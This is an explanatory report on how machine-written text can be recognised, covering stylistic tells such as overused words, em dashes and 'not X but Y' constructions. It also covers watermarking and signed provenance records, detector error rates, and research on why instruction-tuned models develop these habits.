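# Stylistic Tells of Machine-Written Text, How They Are Erased, and What Can Establish Provenance

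## How language models write, and three ways to trace a text

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. People use these models to write whole texts and to correct, translate or rephrase their own. Teachers, editors, courts and regulators therefore often want to know a text's provenance, meaning where it came from and what was done to it. They can look for evidence in the text's style, in a hidden statistical pattern that the model's provider placed in it, or in a signed record that accompanies it.

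Text that a person drafts and a chatbot polishes is a difficult case for every method of tracing text. Suppose a student who writes in a second language drafts a 500-word field report and asks a chatbot to polish it. The chatbot changes "The weather today was cold and with many clouds" to "The weather today was cold and overcast." The observations and the order of the report are the student's, but some of the words are now the model's. Offices produce the same mixture. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) pointed to communications teams that use the chatbot Claude to clean up press releases that people drafted.

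### How a model picks a word

A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its vocabulary may hold some 250,000 of them, according to the machine-learning educator Raschka in *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works*. After the chatbot has written "The weather today was cold and", the model uses all the text so far, including the student's request and draft, to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The program then draws one token at random according to those probabilities and adds it to the text. Both steps repeat for each new token until the program draws one that marks the end or reaches a length limit.

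The weather sentence is adapted from *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. "Sugary" is a very unlikely continuation, while "overcast" and "grey" are both likely, and which of the two appears hardly matters to a reader. Suppose the model gives "grey" 45%, "overcast" 36% and "damp" 9%, and spreads the last 10% over thousands of other tokens. Sampling from the full vocabulary would occasionally produce nonsense. Raschka shows this with 10,000 draws from a simplified distribution for the prompt "The capital of Germany is", which produced "Berlin" 9,997 times and meaningless fragments three times.

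Many systems prevent this by drawing from a shortlist. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling adds tokens in order of probability until their combined probability reaches p. With k set to 3, the program keeps only "grey", "overcast" and "damp" and rescales their probabilities to 50%, 40% and 10%.

Another setting, the temperature τ, adjusts the probabilities before the draw. The program raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results so that they add up to one. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the most likely candidates, and a temperature above 1 shifts it towards the less likely ones.

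| Temperature | "grey" | "overcast" | "damp" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60% | 38% | 2% | 1.10 bits |
| 1 | 50% | 40% | 10% | 1.36 bits |
| 2 | 43% | 38% | 19% | 1.51 bits |

The last column gives the entropy, which measures how open the choice is. It is the sum, over all candidates, of −p log₂ p, where p is a candidate's probability. A fair coin flip has an entropy of exactly 1 bit. If "Berlin" has 99.9% and a single rival has the rest, the entropy is about 0.01 bits, so there is effectively no choice. Much of the work of polishing a draft has similarly low entropy. If the student asks only for grammar corrections, the model mostly copies existing words and has a real choice only where it corrects something.

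The probabilities come from training, which has two main stages. In the first, the developer runs the model over a very large collection of text and adjusts its internal numbers so that the token that really came next gets a higher probability. The resulting model can continue almost any text in almost any manner, good or bad. In the second stage, people compare answers and say which they prefer, and the developer adjusts the model again to make the preferred kind more probable. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) notes that training on human feedback can lower entropy, and that larger or more advanced models also tend to be more certain of the next token. This matters for tracing text because a model with fewer open choices leaves less room for a hidden pattern.

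### Three kinds of evidence, and who has to cooperate

Stylistic evidence relies on tells, which are words, constructions and layout habits that appear more often in model output than in comparable human writing. Anthropic itself mentions the construction "this isn't [X], it's [Y]" and the word "quietly" as examples. A style-based detector is software that estimates whether a model wrote a text from the text alone, without a secret key. A teacher can paste in the field report without asking the student or the chatbot's maker, and the method applies just as well to models whose makers would refuse to help.

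That independence has drawbacks. Dathathri and colleagues point out that such detectors do poorly on text unlike their training data and may wrongly flag writing by some groups, such as non-native speakers, more often than others. The student in the example belongs to one of those groups. The differences between human and machine text may also shrink as models improve, so a detector's makers have to keep retraining it.

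A watermark is added as the model writes. When several tokens would do equally well, the program uses a secret key to choose among them. Over many such choices, this creates a pattern that readers cannot see but a matching detector can measure. In the polished report, "overcast" might contribute to the pattern, but a word the model copied from the student contributes almost nothing.

Watermarking requires the provider to build the watermark into its sampling and to let others use the detector. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview of its detector for eligible organisations, including regulators, law enforcement, the media and educational organisations, so a student's teacher may have no direct way to check. A writer who runs an open model on a private computer can also leave the watermark out. Even as OpenAI introduces text watermarking and detection,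 its *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls them early technologies with significant limitations.

A signed record is attached to a file and is separate from the text itself. Under the main standard, Content Credentials (C2PA), software can add a cryptographically signed note about how the file was made. A reader can then check who issued the note and whether anyone has altered it. Anthropic attaches these notes to supported files that Claude creates, such as PNG and JPEG images. The method works only if the tool writes the note and everyone who later handles the file keeps it, because converting or re-saving a file can remove it. If the student copies the polished paragraphs into a web form, any note attached to the original file is not copied with them.

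A provider can also store everything its models generate and search the store for a match. Dathathri and colleagues list this as a separate approach and note its drawbacks. It requires scale and coordination, and the provider has to keep a copy of every user's exchanges. The student's report would be easy to find in such a store, but so would everything else the student had typed to the provider's models.

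### Four questions about one polished draft

"Did AI write this?" covers at least four questions: whether a model produced the words, which model it was, how much the student contributed, and who is responsible for the content. For the field report, these questions have different answers. *Authorship Attribution in the Era of LLMs* (2024), a survey of the research, treats detecting machine text, attributing it to a model, and analyzing jointly written text as separate problems. It does not include responsibility, which no measurement of the text could establish.

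A model produced only some of the words in the polished report, and many detectors cannot indicate that. In *Almost AI, Almost Human*, Saha and Feizi (2025) took 300 human texts from before the wide adoption of language models, had five models polish them to different degrees, and ran twelve detectors on the results. GLTR, a detector that checks how predictable each word is, flagged 6.83% of the untouched texts and 40.87% after GPT-4o was instructed to make extremely minor edits. More polishing did not reliably raise detection rates further. One detector based on the RoBERTa language model flagged 47.69% of texts after minor polishing and only 51.98% after major polishing. Newer detectors may do better than these, but a yes-or-no verdict cannot show that a text was only lightly edited.

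Editing also seems to leave a different kind of trace from writing, not just a fainter one. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, measured 14 features of style in about 45,000 human and machine-written texts and in 273,420 human texts that models had edited. Fully generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and spread its words more evenly. A simple classifier could usually tell the two apart with over 90% accuracy, though this fell to about 79% for GPT-OSS 120B. Edited text had only a slightly more varied vocabulary than its human source and spread its words less evenly. The features separated edited text well from generated text but much less well from human text, which is the comparison that matters to the student.

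*Every Step Counts* (2025) defines model attribution as identifying the specific model, or even the version of a model, that generated a text. Style can support a guess. A watermark, where there is one, is better evidence because each provider has its own key. Anthropic's detector can indicate that Claude was probably involved in the field report, but if it finds nothing, another company's model may still have polished it.

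It is harder to determine how much the student contributed, partly because "how much" has more than one meaning. *MixDetect* (Bao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measures machine editing by its scope Q, the share of words affected, and its intensity M, the average size of the change in those words. The overall amount is S = QM. Suppose the chatbot lightly adjusted 200 of the report's 500 words, with an average intensity of 0.25. Then Q is 0.4 and S is 0.1. If it had instead added 50 of the 500 words itself, which counts as intensity 1, Q would be 0.1 and S would still be 0.1, although the student might regard these as very different kinds of help. The detector estimates both quantities word by word from the finished text, without seeing the draft. In tests, its overall estimate rose when a model edited a text further and fell when people edited machine-written text.

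Even a perfect value of S would describe only the wording. *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency*, a commentary in Monash University's Monash Lens, describes a researcher who asks Claude to put hard-won ideas into fluent English. The finished paper may carry the same watermark as a list of productivity hacks that Claude generated on its own. Anthropic acknowledges that its method cannot distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. Evidence about who had the ideas has to come from other sources, such as earlier drafts or a conversation with the writer.

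Responsibility for a text depends on rules and on what people did. Anthropic states that its watermark does not affect ownership or legal responsibility. The think tank CEPA notes that the EU's labelling duty for texts on matters of public interest exempts content that has undergone genuine human review or editorial control. A press officer who checks and approves a release polished by a model is responsible for it, no matter which words the model supplied.

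### What a detector's error rates mean

Most detectors give each text a score, and whoever runs the detector picks a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. Suppose three machine-written texts score 9, 7 and 4, and three human-written ones score 6, 3 and 2. With the threshold at 6.5, the detector catches two of the three machine texts and flags none of the human ones. Its false negative rate, the share of machine-written texts it misses, is 33%. Its false positive rate, the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags, is 0%. If the threshold is lowered to 3.5, the detector catches all three machine texts but also flags the human text that scored 6, so the false positive rate rises to 33%.

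At a threshold of 1, the same detector flags all six texts, so its catch rate is 100% but it is useless. Anyone can reach any catch rate by moving the threshold, so the figure means little without the false positive rate. Rijo's (2026) news report, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, gives a catch rate of about 80% for OpenAI's watermark on 200-token passages, at a target false positive rate of 1%. The share of a detector's flags that are correct also depends on what share of the texts it checks are machine-written.

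Researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't depend on the choice of threshold. It is the chance that a random machine text scores above a random human one. The six texts above make nine such pairs, and the machine text scores higher in all but one, where it scores 4 and the human text scores 6. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It is useful for comparing detectors, but it can be misleading for a school or a court, which uses a single threshold, usually a strict one. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), one detector had an AUROC of 0.80 on one set of texts and 0.78 on another, but at a false positive rate of 5% it caught more of the machine texts in the second set (52%) than in the first (46%).

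The second set consisted of cases like the student's. The researchers had models edit 936 human drafts to three different degrees and still counted the edited versions as human. At a 5% false positive rate, the detector caught 79% of fully machine-written texts when the human drafts were unedited, but 52% when they were the most heavily edited. Editing raises the human drafts' scores, so keeping the false positive rate at 5% requires a higher threshold, and more machine-written texts then score below it. Saha and Feizi kept their thresholds fixed, so the same problem appeared in their test as a jump in flagged drafts. A published error rate therefore depends on whether the testers decided beforehand to count polished drafts as human or machine-written.

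## Words and constructions that models overuse

To establish that a word or construction is a tell, researchers must count how often it appears in model output and in comparable human writing. "Overcast" in the student's field report is a tell only if models use it more often in weather reports than people do. Some researchers have a model continue a text that a person wrote and compare the result with the person's own continuation. Others compare one kind of writing, such as scientific abstracts, from before and after November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. Researchers have found tells in vocabulary, syntax, punctuation and the structure of whole documents.

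### Counting excess words

*Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez et al., 2025) compares how often words appeared in abstracts with the frequency expected from earlier years. Statisticians estimated the Covid death toll in the same way, by comparing the number of deaths with the number expected from earlier years. The study covers 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature.

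For each word and year, they computed p, the share of abstracts that contain the word at least once. They then projected an expected share q for 2024 from the shares in 2021 and 2022. They left out 2023 because chatbots could already have affected it. The projection extends the trend by two years but never lets it fall:

q = p₂₀₂₂ + 2 × max(p₂₀₂₂ − p₂₀₂₁, 0)

If a word was already becoming rarer, the method assumes that its share stays at the 2022 level. This tends to make q too high, so the method is more likely to understate an excess than to overstate it. It measures the excess as both the gap p − q and the ratio p/q.

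Suppose "salient" appeared in 1.0% of abstracts in 2021 and 1.2% in 2022. The expected share for 2024 is then 1.2 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.6%. If 4.0% of the 2024 abstracts contain it, the gap is 2.4 percentage points and the ratio is 2.5. The gap is better for picking out common words, and the ratio is better for rare ones. A rise from 0.1% to 1% has a ratio of 10 but a gap of only 0.9 points, while a rise from 50% to 60% has a gap of 10 points but a ratio of only 1.2.

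In 2024, "delves" was 28 times as common as expected and "underscores" 13.8 times. "Potential" exceeded its expected frequency by 5.2 percentage points and "crucial" by 3.7. That year 454 words passed the threshold for excess, compared with 190 in 2021, the highest count of the pandemic years. The pandemic words were nearly all about content, such as "respiratory" and "remdesivir", and a new disease can explain their sudden rise. Of the 2024 words, 379 were matters of style, two thirds of them verbs, and no event in medicine explains a sudden rise in a word like "underscores".

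If only model use raised the frequency of "salient", models were used on at least 2.4% of the abstracts. The true share could be much larger, because a model can rewrite an abstract without adding that word. A set of words gives a higher minimum. Each abstract that contains any of the words counts once, no matter how many it contains. If 30% of abstracts would be expected to contain at least one of the words and 42% do, models were used on at least 12% of the abstracts.

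Kobak and colleagues measured this gap with two lists that had no words in common. Ten common words, including "across", "additionally" and "comprehensive", gave a gap of 13.4 percentage points, and 291 rarer words gave 13.6. The average of the two is behind the often-quoted finding that models helped with at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts.

That figure is now out of date, and it was a loose minimum even for its own year. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, showed how to tighten it. In the invented example, 30% of abstracts would contain a listed word anyway, so a model can produce an excess only among the other 70%. Even if every abstract written with a model's help contained a listed word, a 12-point gap would require model use in 12/70, or 17%, of all abstracts. In general the minimum is (P − Q)/(1 − Q), where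 P and Q are the observed and expected shares for the whole list. Using this formula and the full text of papers, they estimated that 89% of biomedical papers showed signs of model use by the end of 2025. A paper counts if a model helped with any one section.

Both studies assume that people's own vocabulary would have kept to its earlier trend, but there is some evidence against this. The Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* describes research that found "delve" and "meticulous" becoming more common in conversational podcasts after ChatGPT's release, though the speakers are unlikely to be reading out a chatbot's text. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be much smaller and slower than the effect of direct model use, but their method cannot separate the two. It also misses writers who delete the conspicuous words. The method's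 minimum estimate of model use was about 5% for the United Kingdom and about 20% for China, South Korea and Taiwan. Scientists in those three countries may use models more, or native speakers may be better at noticing and removing unnatural words.

### Tells on the open web

Biomedical abstracts are a narrow genre. *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), an analysis for the Pew Research Center, uses 490,000 English-language pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive, with 10,000 drawn at random from each of 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. For pages published after ChatGPT's release, it counts em dashes, Oxford commas (the comma before "and" in a list), 27 words and phrases that models favour, and constructions like "it's not just X, it's Y". The table gives uses per 10,000 words, averaged over each half-year.

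| Crawls from | Em dashes | Oxford commas | Listed vocabulary | "Not X but Y" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 5.79 | 34.04 | 11.94 | 0.87 |
| Late 2023 | 4.20 | 42.57 | 21.42 | 1.88 |
| Early 2025 | 6.30 | 48.35 | 24.79 | 2.52 |
| Early 2026 | 11.19 | 55.51 | 26.02 | 2.36 |

Over the whole period, em dashes nearly doubled in frequency, the listed vocabulary more than doubled, and the "not X but Y" construction nearly tripled. The construction is still rare, at about one use in 4,200 words, and most of its rise falls between the first two rows. From late 2023 to early 2026, the construction grew by only about a quarter and the vocabulary by about a fifth, while em dashes became 2.7 times as frequent.

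The first row is probably the weakest baseline. According to the Pew Research Center's account of its methods, only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, and undated pages could not enter these counts. In early 2023, few of the dated pages could have been new enough to qualify. The near-tripling of "not X but Y" depends on that row, unlike the increase in em dashes.

The counts also combine pages written by people with pages written by models, so they measure how common the items are across the web but not how often models use them. Some of the 27 listed items are ordinary words, such as "key", "significant" and "valuable".

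### Grammar and stock phrases

*Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024) compares how models and humans continue the same texts. The researchers took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, ranging from podcast transcripts and fiction to academic articles. They gave six models the first passage and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They then compared each result with the human author's second passage on 66 features from a standard linguistic scheme, which covers grammar as well as words.

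GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. These clauses are built around an "-ing" verb, and models often attach them to the end of a sentence, as in "dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows". GPT-4o used nominalizations, which are nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development" and "robustness", at 2.1 times the human rate. It joined words of the same part of speech with "and" nearly twice as often as humans did, and it more often began a sentence with a "that" clause, as in "That the rain came early surprised nobody". It used agentless passives, such as "the samples were collected", at roughly half the human rate.

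GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human authors and "tapestry" 155 times as often, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its passages. Such words are unremarkable in some fiction, but the model also used them in news and academic prose. It had been told to match the style of the passage it had just received, so a vague prompt is unlikely to explain the mismatch.

Editing produces similar changes. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) compared essays that people wrote themselves with essays they wrote with models, and found that the second group had half as many pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives. When the researchers asked models for minimal edits to existing essays, pronouns still fell by 31% to 56% and adjectives rose by 40% to 87%. People who revised essays typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. A student who writes "I saw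 that the clouds came from the west" may well get back a sentence without the "I", even after asking for only light edits.

Other tells are patterns of phrasing. Bestvater and colleagues note that models are more likely than people to list things in threes. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found more negations in model-influenced scientific text, which would fit the "not X but Y" habit. *Your shareholder letter sounds like ChatGPT wrote it* (Liebergall, 2026) reports that the financial magazine Barron's found "it's not X, it's Y" in 208 corporate documents in 2025. That count can't show overuse without a figure for earlier years to compare it with.

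Models also reuse the same stock phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) reports that "one of the most" occurred 2,787 times in the large model-written collection and 870 times in the large human one, and that people used a wider range of both words and phrases. Shan, Lee and Hao, however, found that fully generated text has a more varied vocabulary than human text. Both findings could be true if a single generated text rarely repeats itself while thousands of them use the same limited range of words and phrases. A teacher reading thirty essays on the same topic might then notice repetition that isn't visible in any one of them.

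### Punctuation

The em dash is the best-known punctuation tell, but it has become less reliable. McGill University cites an independent researcher who found that GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, used em dashes 3.28 times as often as human writers in standard essays. The Economist's *How to Spot AI Writing* (quoted in Gruber, Daring Fireball, 11 August 2026) tested newer versions of four chatbots.

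The newspaper gave ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok short AI-generated summaries of its own articles and had them write full versions without searching the web. It compared human and machine prose across 55,940 sentences and 1.2 million words. It also compared the chatbots' texts with journalism from three American news organisations and excerpts from novels published between 1950 and 2022, to avoid mistaking its house style for human writing in general.

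In The Economist's study, only Claude used more em dashes than the human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer than the human writers or the other chatbots. The chatbots also used fewer commas and semicolons and hardly any parentheses. They wrote longer sentences and overused "and" more than any other word. The Economist attributes the sparse punctuation partly to the long sentences and partly to the lack of quotations from experts. The study's design may have contributed to that lack, since the chatbots had only a summary to work from and no web access to find quotations.

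These results are compatible with the rising number of em dashes on the web, because a crawl from early 2026 includes pages made with older models as well as pages made with Claude. The human baseline also matters, since a number of dashes that looks suspicious in a school essay might be normal in a magazine. The Economist compared chatbots with professional writers. The Wikipedia guide quoted in FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) makes a narrower claim, that models use em dashes more often than nonprofessional writers in the same genre and put them where people would more likely use commas, parentheses or colons.

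### Layout and document structure

Wikipedia's Signs of AI writing, a guide maintained by volunteers who clean up machine-written articles, is the fullest public catalogue of tells above the level of the sentence. Its October 2026 version lists Markdown, a notation that uses asterisks for bold type and number signs for headings, among the most common signs in new machine-written text. Wikipedia has its own markup, so these symbols stand out when an editor pastes in a chatbot's answer. They would not suggest machine writing in a programmer's notes, because programmers use Markdown all the time.

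The guide's other current signs include disclaimers about which sources were available, vague claims that one thing is connected with another, and stock remarks about a subject's media coverage. Inflated significance is an older sign that is still familiar. A 2024 version of the article on Catalonia's statistical institute described its founding in 1989 as "marking a pivotal moment in the evolution of regional statistics in Spain". The phrase combines a participial ending, a word from Pew's list and a claim of importance that the date alone does not support. The guide also warns that such inflation can replace specific facts, so that "inventor of the first train-coupling device" might become "a revolutionary titan of industry".

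Because the guide describes problems in encyclopedia articles, some of its signs do not apply to other kinds of writing. A funding application, for example, is supposed to explain why its subject matters.

### How the models differ

Models share some of these habits, but each also has its own. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a classifier on answers that ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini and DeepSeek gave to the same prompts. The classifier identified the source of new answers 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. These differences seem to persist when models imitate other writers. *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) had six models imitate the reviews of particular people, and each model's reviews still formed a separate cluster on a map of style.

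Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, compare such habits to an idiolect, one person's way of using a language. They gave six recent models identical prompts about topics such as climate and maths anxiety. The rate of contractions such as "don't" ranged from about 1,200 to more than 30,000 per million words, or from fewer than one to about fifteen in a 500-word essay. A teacher who is suspicious of essays without contractions would catch some written by the model with the lowest rate, but none by the model with the highest.

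Models also differ in vocabulary. In an earlier study of texts about diabetes, Rudnicka found that ChatGPT preferred "glucose" and Gemini preferred "sugar". In grammar, Reinhart and colleagues found that two versions of GPT-4o joined whole clauses with "and" less often than people did and used softening adverbs such as "barely" more often, while every version of Meta's Llama 3 did the reverse.

Current models can recognise these differences without special training. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) collected stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 developers, and asked leading models to name the source of each text. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The traits the models associated with Gemini included clichés and invented quotations. For the other eight developers,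 the success rate was at most 35%. The models usually mistook Moonshot's Kimi K3 for Claude and Alibaba's Qwen3.8 for GPT, perhaps because some developers train their models on the output of other developers' models. A style that resembles Claude's is therefore weaker evidence for Claude than the 98% suggests, unless Kimi can be ruled out.

### One tell in one text

Suppose people write a "not X but Y" sentence once in 5,000 words and some model does so five times as often. A 500-word report then has a 39% chance of containing at least one if the model wrote it, and a 10% chance if a person did. Among 1,000 such reports, of which the model wrote 100, about 39 machine-written and 86 human-written ones will contain the construction. If a teacher treated it as proof of machine writing, more than two thirds of the resulting accusations would be false.

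Some words, such as "delves", are much stronger evidence. It appeared in about 28 times as many 2024 abstracts as expected without models, so only about one in 28 of the abstracts containing it would have been expected anyway. But few abstracts contained it, and the ratio holds only for that genre and year. Common words appear in more abstracts but are weaker evidence. In December 2025, half of the biomedical abstracts that Holzwarth and colleagues examined contained "these", compared with an expected 33%, so about two thirds of the abstracts with the word would have had it anyway.

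Writing also varies greatly from person to person. Rudnicka and Juzek cite a study in which a human text was closer to a model's text than to another human's. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) accounts for such variation by comparing the difference between model and human passages with the normal variation between consecutive passages of human writing. A reader who judges a text by one dash or one "pivotal" does not account for it. Alex Mahadevan, a media-literacy specialist who has always liked em dashes, told the Reuters Institute that each time he uses one, he now wonders whether people will think a chatbot wrote the text.

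Combining many tells works far better, within limits. When Reinhart and colleagues gave a classifier all 66 features, it mistook only 4.2% of model texts for human ones, but 9.8% of human texts for a model's. *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* reports an AUROC of only 0.65 for a similar combination of features on scientific writing. Reinhart and colleagues also tested their classifiers on scientific abstracts by GPT-3.5, where neither the model nor the genre was in the training data. Accuracy dropped sharply, and the classifiers trained on text from Llama models without instruction training did no better than chance.

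## Why these habits arise and how fast they fade

Models learn to write from human text, yet they use words like "delve" and "tapestry" much more often than people do. Instruction training turns a program that only continues text into one that answers requests. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) cites Reinhart and colleagues' finding that a model's style differs more from human style after this stage than before it. Something in the later training therefore seems to create or strengthen many of the tells.

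### What the training text contains

The simplest explanation is that the overused words are common in the models' training text. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, tested this on scientific English. They identified 50 words that had become much more common in PubMed abstracts between 2020 and 2024 without an obvious cause in science or world events. They then had GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, summarize 10,000 abstracts from 2020 and write new abstracts from the summaries. Twenty-one of the 50 words, including "delves", "intricate" and "underscores", were significantly more common in the model's abstracts than in the human ones.

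OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's training data, so Juzek and Ward checked some likely sources: PubMed and arXiv abstracts, news texts and Wikipedia. The 21 words were far rarer in all of these than in GPT-3.5's abstracts. Some other source might use the words more often, but a model asked for a scientific abstract should draw mainly on scientific prose, where they were rare.

According to a popular variant of this explanation, "delve" is common in the English of countries such as Nigeria, where AI companies have hired people to rate answers. Juzek and Ward found no sign of this in the International Corpus of English, but most of its national collections contain only about a million words, too few to rule the idea out. PubMed authors used "delve" about 0.6 times per million words in 2020, so even if writers in one country used it several times as often, a collection that size would contain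 only a handful of examples.

### What human raters reward

To find out whether later training was responsible, Juzek and Ward compared the base version of Meta's Llama 2, which was trained only to predict text, with the chat version, which Meta also trained on example dialogues and human ratings. They measured each version's average entropy per word on the human abstracts and on GPT-3.5's. The base version scored almost the same on both, 1.616 and 1.633. The chat version scored 1.051 on the human abstracts and 0.886 on the machine-written ones, so its later training had made text from another company's chatbot easier for it to predict.

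The two versions share an architecture, so architecture is an unlikely cause. But the comparison covers whole abstracts, not the 21 words specifically, and it can't separate the effect of the ratings from that of the example dialogues.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, gave the base and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 the first halves of 9,853 abstracts to continue. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 uses per million words in the base version to 51.4 in the instruction-trained one, and the verb "underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. They then recruited people in Africa and Southeast Asia, to resemble the workers who rate answers for AI companies, and showed them pairs of abstracts on the same topic and of nearly the same length, one with many such words and one with few. Across 4,039 valid ratings, people chose the abstract with more of these words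 52.4% of the time.

That is a very slight preference, but training can enlarge it. In the standard mathematics of preference training, training multiplies the model's odds of writing one text rather than another by the raters' odds to the power 1/β, where β controls how closely the model is held to its earlier behaviour. The raters' odds are 52.4/47.6, or 1.10. With β at 0.1, a common value, the multiplier is 1.10¹⁰, or about 2.6. In this idealized case, a model that used to write the two versions equally often would write the richer one 72% of the time.

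However, people chose the richer abstract only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase. In the 2024 study, people also disliked abstracts that used "delve" in the first sentence. Juzek and Ward suspect that participants already associated such words with chatbots, which the raters of earlier models would not have done. That is plausible, but the experiments still provide no direct evidence that people like "nuanced" or "delve", the two words that most need explaining.

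It is also unclear why raters would like the other words. They may be in a hurry and take certain words as a sign of quality. They also tend to be young, and nearly all the overused words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so the models may have sped up an existing trend.

Boggia proposes that "not X but Y" has a similar origin, since web advertising is full of the construction and raters like confident, emphatic answers. In speeches, three Claude models used it 33.5 times per 10,000 words, compared with 14.9 in human speeches. In informal answers to questions, the models used it only 1.3 times per 10,000 words, compared with 8.2 for people. This suggests that the models have learned to associate it with persuasion, since more frequent use overall would have raised both figures. But the evidence is thin, because the human speakers included Lincoln and Jefferson and, as Boggia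 notes, neither difference would remain significant after a strict correction for the number of genres tested.

### How preference training narrows style

Some tells are so extreme that raters' taste is unlikely to explain them. Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) found in *Antislop* that Google's Gemma 3 12B used the name "Elara" in its stories about 85,500 times as often as human writers do.

Such habits could come from a general narrowing of the model's choices. The chat version of Llama 2 had lower entropy than the base version even on human-written abstracts (1.051 against 1.616). Paech and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback significantly reduced the variety of a model's output compared with training on examples alone.

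Suppose a model gives "Elara" a probability of 30% and seven other names 10% each. If training sharpens these probabilities as much as a temperature of 0.25 would, "Elara" rises to 92%, even though no rater expressed a view on names. A reader of one story will see nothing odd about the heroine's name, but thousands of stories will share it. Sharpening can only enlarge an existing lead, so it does not explain why "Elara" was already ahead.

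### What remains unexplained about the em dash

None of the proposed causes explains the em dash on its own. The software engineer Goedecke notes in *Why do AI models use so many em-dashes?* that GPT-3.5 did not overuse em dashes, while GPT-4o used about ten times as many. GPT-3.5 also wrote one token at a time, which counts against the theory that models overuse dashes because they are especially convenient for writing that way. Raters' dialect is also an unlikely cause. In a collection of Nigerian English that Goedecke checked, dashes were less than a tenth as frequent as in English generally.

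Goedecke's own theory is that AI companies began scanning old printed books after 2022, and that the models picked up the books' punctuation. Dashes peaked around 1860 at about 0.35 per 100 words, compared with 0.25 to 0.275 in recent decades. But a model trained only on prose from 1860 would then use about a third more dashes than a modern writer, which is too small a difference to explain why a model would use ten times as many as its predecessor. Goedecke also wonders why models that picked up this punctuation don't otherwise write like Melville.

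*The Last Fingerprint* (Freeburg, 2026) traces models' em dash habit to Markdown, in which dashes mark list items and breaks between sections. On this theory, a model told to write plain prose drops its headings and bullet points but keeps the em dash, because the dash is also ordinary punctuation. Freeburg had twelve models write essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.09 and DeepSeek V3 used 6.95, while two Llama models used none. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23 and ranged from 0.33 to 17.12.

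All of these models probably learned from a great deal of Markdown, so the differences must come largely from what each company did afterwards. Freeburg argues that Markdown creates a tendency that later training strengthens or suppresses. In the only direct test, the base version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote four em dashes in 8,186 words, far below the human average, and the instruction-trained version wrote none. This is only weak evidence for a built-in tendency, and it doesn't support the claim that later training strengthens one.

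According to 99% Invisible's *The Em Dash*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his team added more em dashes because users liked them, and that there were now too many. This may well explain ChatGPT's habit, but not why Claude and DeepSeek share it or why Llama doesn't. Some companies may have trained on ChatGPT's output, although Goedecke doubts that this accounts for the Chinese models. Comparing a dash-heavy model before and after its later training would test whether that training causes the habit. OpenAI and Anthropic have not released the base versions needed, but DeepSeek has published one for V3, which Freeburg did not test.

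### How developers remove a tell

A developer who knows about a tell can reduce it, whatever its cause. On 14 November 2025, Altman announced that ChatGPT would follow custom instructions not to use em dashes. Engadget's *OpenAI says ChatGPT will listen if you tell it not to use* notes that the chatbot had previously ignored such instructions. The change did not alter the default. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT finally fixes the em dash habit because punctuation matters* adds that users had to save the preference in their settings, since a request in the conversation might not work.

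Altman's post gave no figures, but Freeburg's tests from early 2026 show how much the models differed in their use of em dashes. The table gives the number per 1,000 words for four models under three sets of instructions.

| Model | Essay request only | Also told to avoid Markdown | Also told to avoid em dashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 11.5 | 8.2 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.5 | 0.2 | 0 |
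| DeepSeek V3 | 8.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 |

Without any instruction about style, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used over 90% fewer em dashes than its GPT-4.1, and fewer than the average human essay. Freeburg did not test whether the writing got better or worse. The Markdown theory does not easily explain why Claude dropped nearly all its em dashes when given an instruction that never mentioned them.

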